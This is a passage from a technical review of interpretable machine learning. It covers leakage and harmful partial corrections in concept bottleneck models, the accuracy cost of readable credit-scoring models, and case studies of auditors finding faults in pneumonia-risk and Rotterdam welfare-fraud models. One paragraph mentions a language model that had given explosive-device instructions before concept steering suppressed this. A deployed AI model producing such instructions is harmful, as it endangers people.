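Espinosa Zarlenga's training term deals with the case where every concept is correct, but a busy doctor or loan officer will usually check only a few. Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined these partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They prove that even when the two conditions for benign leakage hold (localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as one likes), replacing a wrong concept with the right one can increase the error by any amount.

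For example, a model might have to identify birds in poor light, where grey wings look black, and white wings look grey. Its wing-colour concept makes these mistakes, but its leftover channel records that the light is poor. The final step learns to compensate, so "black" in poor light leads to a grey-winged species and "grey" in poor light to a white-winged one. If a birdwatcher then corrects "black" to "grey" for a grey-winged bird, the leftover channel still indicates poor light, so the prediction changes from the right species to a white-winged one.

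Verghese and colleagues tested whether correcting concepts could make predictions worse in bird models with 50 concepts and a leftover channel. They drew up 80 concept lists and tried 512 random orders of correction for each. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term added to training, it reduced the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one point where the model did worse than with no corrections.

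The harm is smaller than this percentage suggests. It is the share of correction orders, not of birds, and an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises even slightly at any of its many steps. The worst rise averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that full correction had caused before. Still, an average can hide large errors in individual cases, including the case of a person contesting a decision.

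To reduce the harm, Verghese and colleagues added a penalty whenever correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse:

penalty = max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

With this penalty, the average worst rise fell to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm increased when the concept lists left out more of what determined the species. A developer who knows that a list has gaps should therefore test a few corrections at a time before inviting people to make them.

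*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another intervention with side effects. Raising the score of every concept labelled as present in a photograph increased accuracy on birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. The model corrected 61% of its errors but misidentified 10% of the birds it had previously identified correctly. When the researchers broke the link between the concept names and the scores, accuracy fell to 53.5%, so the gain depended on what the concepts meant.

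Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address the cause of the problem by updating the leftover channel when someone corrects a concept. Their model learns how concepts and leftover numbers vary together. With one of each, the update is

change in leftover number = (covariance ÷ variance of the concept) × change in concept

If a concept's score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the leftover number, a correction that raises the score by 2 also raises the leftover number by 1. Marcou and colleagues report better predictions with incomplete concept lists, and interventions remained effective. An auditor would still find it hard to say what the leftover number means, and correcting one concept would now also change values that nobody had named.

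### Concepts that a machine chose and scored

All these methods need concept labels for thousands of cases, and many developers now use other models to produce them. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) did this for the task of sorting news articles with pictures into categories. The language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet listed useful concepts. CLIP, which places images and text in the same embedding space, then scored each picture by how close its embedding was to that of each concept's name. A separate model scored the article's text in a similar way, and the paper treated the sum of the two scores as the concept's true value.

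The resulting bottleneck model was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.5% for a version of CLIP without a bottleneck. Moreau and colleagues then measured leakage and found more of it in the concepts that the model predicted least accurately. They reduced the leakage by adding a penalty during training.

Their measure of leakage compares the bottleneck model's scores with the machine-made ones. If CLIP gives every picture of a crowd a high score for "stadium", a model that reproduces this mistake perfectly will show no leakage, even though its concept is wrong. Such a concept has a readable name, but nobody has checked its value against the world, so it meets only half the requirements for a legible feature, much like the outside risk estimate in Rudin's credit data.

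Corrections also become awkward. A radiologist can say whether a bone spur is there, but no reader of a news article could say that the sum of two similarity scores should be 0.31 instead of 0.27. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a way around this that uses a written caption as the bottleneck, so a person can intervene by adding words. To simulate this, the researchers took images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added the correct class's leading concept to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. However, choosing the concept required knowing the right answer, so the result shows that the model responds to good hints, but not that users could supply them.

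### Language models with named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the design to systems that generate text. Some of the model's internal units each stand for a concept, such as sport. These units recognised their concepts almost as well as a version of Llama 3, an openly available language model, trained only to classify text. The gap was less than one percentage point. The researchers then tested whether setting a unit to a high value changed the text to match, for example whether a high value for sport produced text about sport.

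The researchers could control the text in the full model, but their control dropped almost to chance when they left out the part of training meant to keep information about the concepts out of the other units. A unit can therefore detect a concept reliably even when the model does not use that unit to produce its output. Elazar and colleagues found the same gap between detection and use when they erased properties from BERT.

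Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has tried the idea on a larger scale. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The model divides its internal representation into about 33,000 concepts labeled in the training data, about 100,000 that it learned without labels, and a residual for everything else. The score of each possible next token is the exact sum of separate contributions from these parts. On text not seen in training, the concepts supplied more than 84% of the total, and removing the residual made little difference on several benchmarks.

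The 84% combines the labelled concepts with the discovered ones, so it doesn't show how much passed through the labelled ones alone. Someone has to interpret the discovered concepts afterwards, with the same risk of error as for a sparse autoencoder's directions. The company reports an AUC of 0.962 for detecting the labelled concepts in new text, which is good evidence that they match their labels but doesn't rule out that they also carry other information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's later technical report, reports that concepts become easier to separate as models grow, over a thousandfold range of computing power.

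Steerling-8B is also the clearest case of such a design moving from research into a product. Guide Labs has launched Clarity, a platform that runs on a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Users can see which concepts contributed to an output and strengthen or suppress them. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates this on a prompt that had led the model to give instructions for explosive devices. A product launch is weaker evidence than a record of use, and generating text is very different from deciding on loans or benefits. Kalampalikis and colleagues mention applications to medical diagnosis and machine maintenance, but these come from research papers. The studies of leakage and interventions used benchmark images and artificial data, so they cannot show how an operator's staff would behave when a concept looked wrong.

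### Whether people make good corrections

Only someone who knows a concept's right value can usefully correct it. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) gives the example of chest X-rays labelled with 13 attributes. Almost anyone can recognise a fracture or a support device, but it takes a nurse or a physician to recognise an enlarged heart, and a radiologist to recognise some of the other attributes. If the only person who can correct the concepts could also make the diagnosis unaided, the model saves less work than the simulations suggest.

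Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied people using concept bottleneck models. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin conditions. The model gave a diagnosis and predicted 22 clinical concepts, and the doctors could change any of the concept predictions with a slider. The model was right about 70% of the images.

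Seven of the twelve doctors used the sliders. They made 93 interventions, of which 14 changed the model's diagnosis. About half looked like attempts to correct an error. In the others, the doctors moved a concept's slider part of the way or changed it more than once, perhaps because they were unsure or wanted to see how the diagnosis would change.

In the second study, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model's concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card, so players could check them by looking at the cards. Some players had a model that chose the best move 99% of the time, while others had one that did so 81% of the time because the researchers had trained it on aces and sevens of a different design. Of the 52 people who could intervene, 23 did so, and about two-thirds of their interventions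 were on the less accurate model. This suggests that people noticed something was wrong, although only 29 of the 243 interventions changed the recommended move.

Across the two studies, concepts led people to agree with the model more often but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. Showing the concepts without the sliders had a similar effect on accuracy. Furby and colleagues also found that interventions often increased people's trust in the model, sometimes unjustifiably. Agreeing more often with a model that is wrong about three images in ten is a doubtful benefit. With only twelve doctors and 120 diagnoses, the skin study could easily have missed a modest improvement, but the result is far from the large gains seen when programs copied in the right answers.

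The number of concepts may be part of the problem. Furby and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, while the standard bird models have 112 and Steerling-8B has tens of thousands. They also describe a more encouraging experiment in which users of a text document recommender could edit the concept values behind their recommendations, and the edits improved accuracy by 20% to 47%. Those users were correcting a description of their own reading preferences, so they didn't need an expert to tell them the right values.

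## What legibility costs in accuracy

An operator who chooses a readable system can lose accuracy in two places. The model's form may be too simple, so that a scorecard misses patterns that boosted trees would find in the same table. The table itself may also leave out something that a transformer would find in the raw records. Measured in AUC,

total cost = cost of the features + cost of the form

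cost of the features = best model on raw data − best model on named features

cost of the form = best model on named features − simple model on named features

Legibility can reduce accuracy by restricting a model's form or by restricting its features, and published comparisons usually measure only one of these losses. Studies of tabular loan data measure the loss from the model's form, because every model they compare starts from the same columns. Evidence on the loss from hand-designed features comes mostly from companies that hold the raw data, and they rarely publish absolute figures.

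### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO released about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines and asked researchers for an explainable model of default risk. Each application had 23 features from credit bureau files, and about half of the applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on a payment.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that won one of the challenge's awards, built by a team that included Rudin. The team's two-layer additive model sorts the features into ten groups, such as delinquency or length of credit history. A small scorecard for each group produces a probability of default, and a final formula combines the ten probabilities into one. The team also fixed the direction of many effects so that, for example, a longer credit history could never raise the predicted risk.

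They trained each model on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. They tried most models twice, once with the original features and once with each feature cut into bins at the points that best separated defaulters from other borrowers. XGBoost in the table is a popular version of gradient-boosted trees.

| Model | AUC, original features | AUC, binned features |
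|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

The two-layer additive model classified 73.8% of applicants correctly, compared with 73.2% for XGBoost. This lead is small next to the variation between the ten tests, which had a standard deviation of about 0.025, so it is safer to call the result a tie. A tie still shows that readability did not reduce accuracy on these data, and fixing the direction of the effects did not reduce it either. Rudin's slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, round the best black-box results to 73% and 0.80 and conclude that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

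How the features were prepared mattered more than which model was used. On the original features, XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.011. Binning raised logistic regression's score by 0.030 and removed the gap, because a separate weight for each bin lets the formula follow a curved relationship. XGBoost also gained 0.018, which is odd, since trees choose their own cut points. Perhaps XGBoost was overfitting on the original features.

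The team's original paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), states that most algorithms perform almost equally well when each feature is interpretable, perhaps after a little feature engineering. This claim is narrower than the one in the slides, and the FICO data support it well.

A much shorter model did perform worse. Rudin's slides report 71.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.62 for IBM's entry, a six-question model that won first prize. That AUC looks too low. When half of the applicants default, even a yes-or-no answer that is right 71.8% of the time has an AUC of about 0.72. The loss in AUC compared with the two-layer model was therefore probably nearer 0.09 than 0.19.

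### Thirty-three methods on fourteen loan tables

Larger benchmarks are less favourable to legible models. Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classifiers on several credit data sets in 2015. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, summarise the outcome as a consistent AUC gain of 0.03 to 0.05 for ensembles, which combine many models. Researchers used that figure as a reference point for a decade.

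Baesens and colleagues have now compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The best performers were tabular foundation models, which are transformers pretrained on a huge variety of tables, mostly artificial ones. A lender supplies a table of past borrowers with their outcomes and a list of new applicants, and the model predicts the applicants' outcomes without further training. The inputs are named columns, so they are as legible as a scorecard's, but nobody can follow the calculation. The table also includes CatBoost, another version of gradient-boosted trees. The last column gives the observed default rate minus the average predicted rate, so a positive number means the model predicted too few defaults.

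| Model | Average AUC | Observed minus predicted default rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | +1.42 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | +0.68 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | −1.27 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | +0.08 |

TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 tables, though usually by a small margin. Baesens and colleagues estimate a 43% probability that the two are practically equivalent, meaning within 0.01 of each other. Logistic regression did worse than TabPFN-3 on every table, by 0.049 on average.

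That figure probably overstates how much accuracy a readable form loses. Baesens and colleagues gave the logistic regression standardised numbers without binning them, and binning alone added 0.030 on the FICO data. None of their 33 methods was an additive model like the one that tied with XGBoost on that data. When a table had more than 99 features (one had 2,986), they replaced the features with at most 99 principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original features. On those tables, the logistic regression still had the accuracy limits of a simple form, but even it was unreadable.

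The gap also depends on how much data the lender has. Baesens and colleagues shrank nine of the larger tables to test each method on less data. With 750 borrowers, CatBoost led logistic regression by only 0.004 (0.677 against 0.673), while TabPFN-3 reached 0.700. A flexible model like CatBoost needs many examples to gain much over a simpler one, but a foundation model like TabPFN-3 has already learned from other tables.

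Rare defaults had a similar effect. In another experiment, Baesens and colleagues deleted more and more of the defaulters from six large tables and ran every model with its standard settings.

| Default rate | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

Logistic regression scored 0.054 lower than CatBoost at a default rate of 15%, but 0.006 higher at 0.25%. The newer models kept a lead of about 0.03 even at the lower rate, so a lender with few defaults can no longer assume that a simple model is as good as any. However, deleting defaulters from a risky portfolio doesn't quite reproduce a safe one, because the remaining borrowers still come from the risky portfolio.

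The models that ranked borrowers best were worse at predicting how many would default. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 tables. On 100,000 loans, its average error amounts to 1,420 unexpected defaults. Logistic regression has an advantage here because the standard way of fitting it makes the average prediction match the average outcome in the training data. The error matters little to a lender that only needs to rank applicants, but more to a bank that has to set aside money for losses. Baesens and colleagues point out that a separate calibration step can correct it.

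### Ten features and a hybrid

Additive models, which the large benchmark left out, did well on data from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained three models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans issued from then until the end of 2018. With all 87 features, the AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.674 for an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model.

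They then ranked the features by their SHAP values in the XGBoost model and trained additive models on the highest-ranked ones. Performance hardly improved after the first ten, which included the applicant's FICO score, income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. Many of the 87 columns were yes-or-no flags made from four original fields, including the borrower's state, so using only ten features meant dropping fewer original fields than columns.

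Schwartz and colleagues also tested whether pairs of features needed their own terms in the formula. Adding nine pairs improved the F1 score, a measure of how well a model identifies defaulters, by at most 0.4%. One pair produced a pattern that made no financial sense, in which people with high incomes and small loans looked riskier than people with low incomes and large ones. On these data, leaving out the interactions made the model easier to defend and barely lowered its F1 score. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, so a better XGBoost model might have come out slightly ahead.

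The gap was larger for credit card customers in Taiwan. Kanziga and colleagues report an AUC of 0.775 for XGBoost and 0.719 for a logistic scorecard, although their method converts the features to weights of evidence first. Binning is therefore not always enough. They recovered the loss with a hybrid, in which boosted trees learn to predict the scorecard's errors and add a correction:

prediction = scorecard's probability + weight × correction from the trees

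The hybrid reached 0.776. To show how much of each prediction comes from the readable part, Kanziga and colleagues calculate

readable share = scorecard's probability ÷ (scorecard's probability + size of the weighted correction)

The hybrid restored the accuracy by making most decisions partly opaque. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese customers had a readable share of at least 90%.

The hybrid's predictions were also more opaque for some groups than for others. Kanziga and colleagues used it to predict who had a bank account in survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Predictions with a readable share below 70% were 18 percentage points more common for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points more common for people with at most a primary education than for those with more schooling. Part of this follows from the formula for the readable share. If the scorecard gives a probability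 of 0.80 and the correction is 0.05, the readable share is 94%. If the scorecard gives 0.10, the same correction leaves a share of 67%. People with low scorecard probabilities are therefore more likely to count as opaque cases, whatever the trees have learned about them. The group comparison is still useful, because an average loss of legibility can hide differences between groups.

The loan tables suggest that a simple model loses almost no accuracy when someone has prepared the features well and their effects mostly add up. The loss can reach 0.05 when a plain regression has to work with unprepared features, or when the data contain patterns that bins don't capture. An operator can find out which case applies by training an additive model and a boosted-tree model on the same table, which takes much less work than building either into a lending business.

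### What a gap in AUC means for borrowers

An AUC gap of 0.035, the difference between logistic regression and CatBoost in the large benchmark, is hard to picture. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a loan and 20% of them would default. Assume also that the risk scores of defaulters and of other applicants follow two bell curves with the same spread. If the curves' centres are d standard deviations apart, then

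AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.715 corresponds to d = 0.80, and one of 0.750 to d = 0.95. The lender can use better ranking in either of two ways. It can make the same number of loans and have fewer defaults, or it can keep the default rate the same and make more loans.

| AUC | Defaults if the lender makes 6,000 loans | Loans the lender can make at a default rate of 11.7% |
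|---|---|---|
| 0.715 (logistic regression) | 701 | 6,000 |
| 0.750 (CatBoost) | 614 | about 6,880 |
| 0.764 (TabPFN-3) | 578 | about 7,170 |

Moving from logistic regression to CatBoost would either prevent 87 defaults (12% of them) or let about 880 more people borrow. Keeping the readable model would therefore be a substantial cost to the operator, and it would also disadvantage the people turned away. But a gap of 0.006, like the one between the additive model and XGBoost on the FICO data, would change the number of defaults by only about 2%.

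### Raw transactions against hand-made features

All these comparisons use a fixed set of features. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank has also tested adding a transformer that processes the underlying transactions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) started from the bank's existing model, which applied boosted trees to 291 features. Some of these summarised transactions (average spending over a period, for example), while others, including credit bureau scores, came from other sources.

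The nuFormer system converts each transaction into about 14 tokens. These record whether money came in or went out, which of 21 ranges the amount falls in, the month, the day, the weekday and the words of the description. The researchers first trained a transformer with 330 million parameters to predict the next token in customers' histories. They then trained it together with a network that took the 291 features as input, to predict whether a customer would be seriously late with a payment six months later.

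With 203 million rows of training data, the combined system's AUC was 1.25% higher in relative terms than that of the boosted trees. Braithwaite and colleagues do not give the AUC itself. If the boosted trees' AUC was 0.750, the combined system's would be about 0.759. In the example above, that would prevent about 24 of the 614 defaults. Braithwaite and colleagues say the gain is three times what the bank usually sees from a model improvement that matters to the business.

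A smaller experiment, with 10 million rows and about 81 transactions per customer, shows what each source contributed.

| Inputs | AUC compared with the full combination |
|---|---|
| Features and transactions, trained together | – |
| Features plus embeddings not adapted to the task | −0.51% |
| 291 features only | −0.96% |
| Transactions only | −2.83% |

Using only the hand-made features therefore lowered performance by about 1%, and discarding them would have lowered it by nearly three times as much. The hand-made features included facts from outside the transactions, such as the bureau scores, which the transformer on its own did not receive, so the result doesn't show that people summarise transactions better than a transformer does. Where the two sources overlapped, the transformer did very well, since the bank could drop 90% of the redundant hand-made transaction features without any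 loss. The features that remained useful were probably the ones that carried separate information.

The system now helps make credit decisions for more than 100 million people. It kept its advantage on six months of data from after the training period. The same method raised the AUC by 1.81% in a second market and by 2.23% on another lending task. Updating every customer's score takes about five hours a day on 60 high-end graphics processors.

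The old model was already a set of boosted trees, so these gains measure only the accuracy lost by using hand-designed features. A bank that replaced nuFormer with an additive model would also lose whatever accuracy the trees had gained over an additive model. Nubank has not published a comparison of the two.

Revolut reports a much larger gain from PRAGMA, its transformer for banking histories, which Ostroukhov and colleagues trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users. The largest version, with a billion parameters, improved the AUC for credit scoring by 12.4% over the company's earlier model, compared with 6.2% for a version with 10 million parameters. If the earlier model had an AUC of 0.70, the largest version would reach 0.787, a gain nearly twice the gap between logistic regression and TabPFN-3.

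It is hard to know how much accuracy an operator would lose by keeping readable features. Revolut does not disclose the earlier model's score or describe its inputs in detail. PRAGMA reads app navigation and messages as well as payments, so some of the improvement may come from new data. Nubank's comparison is cleaner because transactions were not a new data source for the bank. The benefit also varied by task. For predicting whether a customer would be profitable, PRAGMA's largest version was 2.6% better than the earlier model, and its smallest was 0.8% worse.

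The results show that most of the gain came from PRAGMA's embeddings. Ostroukhov and colleagues also tried a linear model on these embeddings without adapting the transformer to credit scoring. Adapting the largest version added only 1.5%, so the linear model must already have beaten the earlier system by more than 10%. With good inputs, a simple formula lost little accuracy, but those inputs were coordinates that no customer could check.

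Here too, adding named customer attributes, such as account age and membership plan, raised the smallest version's AUC for credit scoring by 4.9%. Sakhno and colleagues also saw a gain when they added named features to a Russian bank's embeddings. At all three banks, the best system used both kinds of input, so readable features alone were less accurate but still carried information that the learned representation lacked.

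### Learning a feature that has a name

Some of the lost accuracy comes from poor hand-made features, and a lender can recover it by improving them. The business lender Slope relies heavily on features that describe recurring payments, such as a customer's payroll or rent. Its existing method looked for fixed intervals between payments, so it handled monthly schedules badly, because months differ in length and payments shift to avoid weekends.

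*CADENCE* replaces this with a small transformer. For each series of payments, it predicts the probability that the next payment will arrive on each of the following 200 days, or not at all. The lender then feeds summaries of this forecast, such as the expected date and the chance that the payments will continue, into its boosted-tree credit model. These quantities are easy to understand, and the lender can check them against the payments that arrive. They are not quite facts, though, because a borrower can't prove what the chance of another payment should have been.

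Slope tested the new features on past credit applications and left the other inputs unchanged. It could have approved 18.2% more applicants at the same loss rate, or had 13.1% lower losses at the same approval rate. The model's overall ranking improved by much less, with a 4.8% rise in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of bad and good borrowers on one side of any cut-off. In the bell-curve example, the same statistic would have to rise by about 17% to allow 15% more loans. Much of Slope's improvement must therefore have come near its approval threshold, unless the approval figure is due to chance. Operators who want to know how much less accurate a readable model is should measure the difference at the threshold they use, because the AUC averages over many thresholds that they don't use.

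### Recommenders

Companies that recommend songs, videos or posts have gone much further towards learned representations. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Zhai and colleagues at Meta treated a user's history as a sequence of actions and trained a model with up to 1.5 trillion parameters to predict what came next. In a live test, it improved the main engagement measure by 12.4% over the existing system. The model also kept improving with more computing power, which earlier systems had largely failed to do.

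The 12.4% doesn't measure the gap between a readable recommender and an unreadable one, because the existing system was already a deep network with embeddings and thousands of features, many of them engineered by people. In a more relevant comparison, a version of Meta's model that represented items only by their content found far fewer of the items people went on to choose than one that learned from people's actions. A song's tempo and genre are much weaker predictors of who will like it than a record of who has listened to it.

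Other research suggests that complexity is not always what improves accuracy. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, tried to reproduce 26 neural methods from leading conferences. They reproduced 12, and simpler methods could beat 11 of those. The simpler methods included nearest neighbours, which recommends what similar users liked, and linear models. The original researchers had often compared their networks with poorly tuned baselines.

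The two findings are compatible, because the reproduced methods ran on small public data sets, while Meta's system learned from billions of actions a day. The simple methods tested by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used the same records of clicks and ratings as the networks, not hand-made descriptions of songs or films. A nearest-neighbour recommendation is still fairly easy to explain by pointing to the items a person liked before. A small service can therefore often have an explainable recommender without losing accuracy, but restricting it to hand-made attributes such as tempo would probably make it much less accurate. On a platform of Meta's size, even simple methods that use clicks and ratings now seem to sacrifice considerable accuracy.

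### Images and text

Images have no table of named features, so the choice is between an unrestricted network and a concept bottleneck. Rudin claims in her slides that interpretable networks can match black boxes even in computer vision. Recent concept models come close on some tasks. The news classifier from Moreau and colleagues and the concept version of Llama 3 each lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

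Such small gaps don't always mean that the named concepts are sufficient, because part of a concept model's accuracy can come from leakage. The loss of accuracy is easier to see when the list of concepts is short. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model with only 22 attributes trailed the hybrid by 26 percentage points, whereas Almudévar and colleagues found that penalising leakage in models with fuller lists lowered accuracy by only a few points on birds and animals.

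Banks have used hand-designed features for decades, and an applicant's payment history predicts default. Nobody has compiled an equally good list of features for most kinds of image. A developer can add features until the list is as accurate as a learned representation, but a longer list is harder for people to check.

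## Whether readable features help auditors find faults

Giving up some accuracy could be worthwhile if auditors find more of the faults in a readable model. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in experiments, and a few investigations of real systems show how auditors found faults.

### Overpriced apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. They all saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predicted prices. The conditions differed only in whether participants saw the model's coefficients or a black box, and whether the model used two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight.

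People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments in the first experiment were included to test whether people would catch the model's errors. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000, almost as much as all 726 square feet of floor area. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who could not. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people with no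 model, and seeing the coefficients made their estimates even less accurate.

The results were much the same with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer put them at a disadvantage. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

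A welfare office might reasonably conclude that caseworkers should form their own view of a case before they see a model's workings. That lesson does not apply to auditors, because participants judged one apartment at a time and were not asked to look for a fault in the model. The researchers did look for one, and they designed the traps by reading the coefficients and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They say that this would have been harder with a black box. The experiments also do not show whether readable features help, because all participants could read the inputs.

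### Teachers and property professionals

For *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The school systems predicted which students would fail, and the property systems predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP explanations). They had to predict the system's output for a particular student or house and name the feature that most affected its predictions overall.

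On average, people did no better with the interpretable models on either task, and they found those models more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree chose the feature at the top as the most important, even though the ranking in their instructions contradicted this. Some participants misunderstood the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the individual student or house. The black boxes were also not fully opaque, because everyone received a ranking of their features. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that a simple formula is enough to make a model easy to understand.

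Bell and colleagues' account of preparing the data is more relevant to auditing. They noticed that two of the student features, absences and past failures, included data from the year whose results the models were supposed to predict. They also saw that zip codes were always the most important features in the housing models, and removed them partly because zip codes correlate strongly with race. Both discoveries depended on the features having names, but neither required a simple model, since a random forest can also rank its inputs.

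*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust in charts that explain biased models. Lower trust may be the right response to a biased model, but an auditor also has to identify the fault.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a potentially deadly fault that a research project found in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. The fault showed up in the readable rules of a less accurate method, which had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

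The team asked doctors about this rule at its next meeting, according to the conference talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, where treatment was good enough to bring their death rate below average. A hospital that relied on the model to send them home would have endangered them.

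Ordinary outcome testing would have missed this. About 11% of the 14,199 patients in one of the data sets died. If the rate were only 6% among those with asthma, a model that predicted a 6% risk for them would be well calibrated. It would also pass a test on new patients from the same hospitals, because those patients would have received the same intensive care. The prediction becomes wrong only when a hospital acts on it. To find the fault, someone had to see the rule and know enough medicine to question it.

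The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what other patterns like it the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive unusually careful treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight.

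Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the same data, with 46 features and ten pairs of features. The model's plots showed the asthma effect again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early or aggressive treatment also explains these two effects. An odd curve for heart rate led them to find that nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates were recorded as zero.

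Here the named inputs and the simple form helped, since a doctor could question each of the 56 plots. That method works best for effects that look strange. If a harmful pattern matched what doctors already believed, they would probably accept it.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model consisted of 500 boosted trees with 315 named inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, 2023) explains how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model for an investigation with WIRED.

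After nearly two years of requests and negotiation, the journalists obtained the code, the list of inputs and the model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally sent it to them in the source code of a file of charts.

The journalists tested all 315 inputs by changing their values and scoring people again. For gender, they made two copies of the data, one that listed everyone as a man and one that listed everyone as a woman, and kept all the other values the same. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box audits to a similar experiment, in which researchers answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés that varied the applicant's apparent race.

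Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the high-risk threshold when nothing else differed. Changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02 to the score, but in the original data women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's. The gap was smaller there because women's other characteristics tended to lower their scores, so a simple comparison of men's and women's scores would have understated the effect of gender.

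Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists set everyone's number of children to one, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tended to have, so a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of having children. When the journalists changed all the inputs about knowledge of Dutch together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

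van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials could have identified the biases before using the model by examining its categories. Others did see the danger early. A WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that government-backed auditors had warned the city about some of the data before it paused the model in 2021. But the list of inputs was a poor guide to how much each one mattered. Whether someone was single had little effect on the score, while the length of their current or last relationship had a larger one. Nobody could have learned this from the names, or realistically by reading 500 trees.

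This audit needed readable features but not a simple model. The journalists could switch a person's gender from man to woman only because gender was a named input. If the city had fed people's bank transactions to a transformer, there would have been no single value to switch. Named inputs also helped them find a gap in the training data. Only 52 of the people in it were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age affected the score more than any other input.

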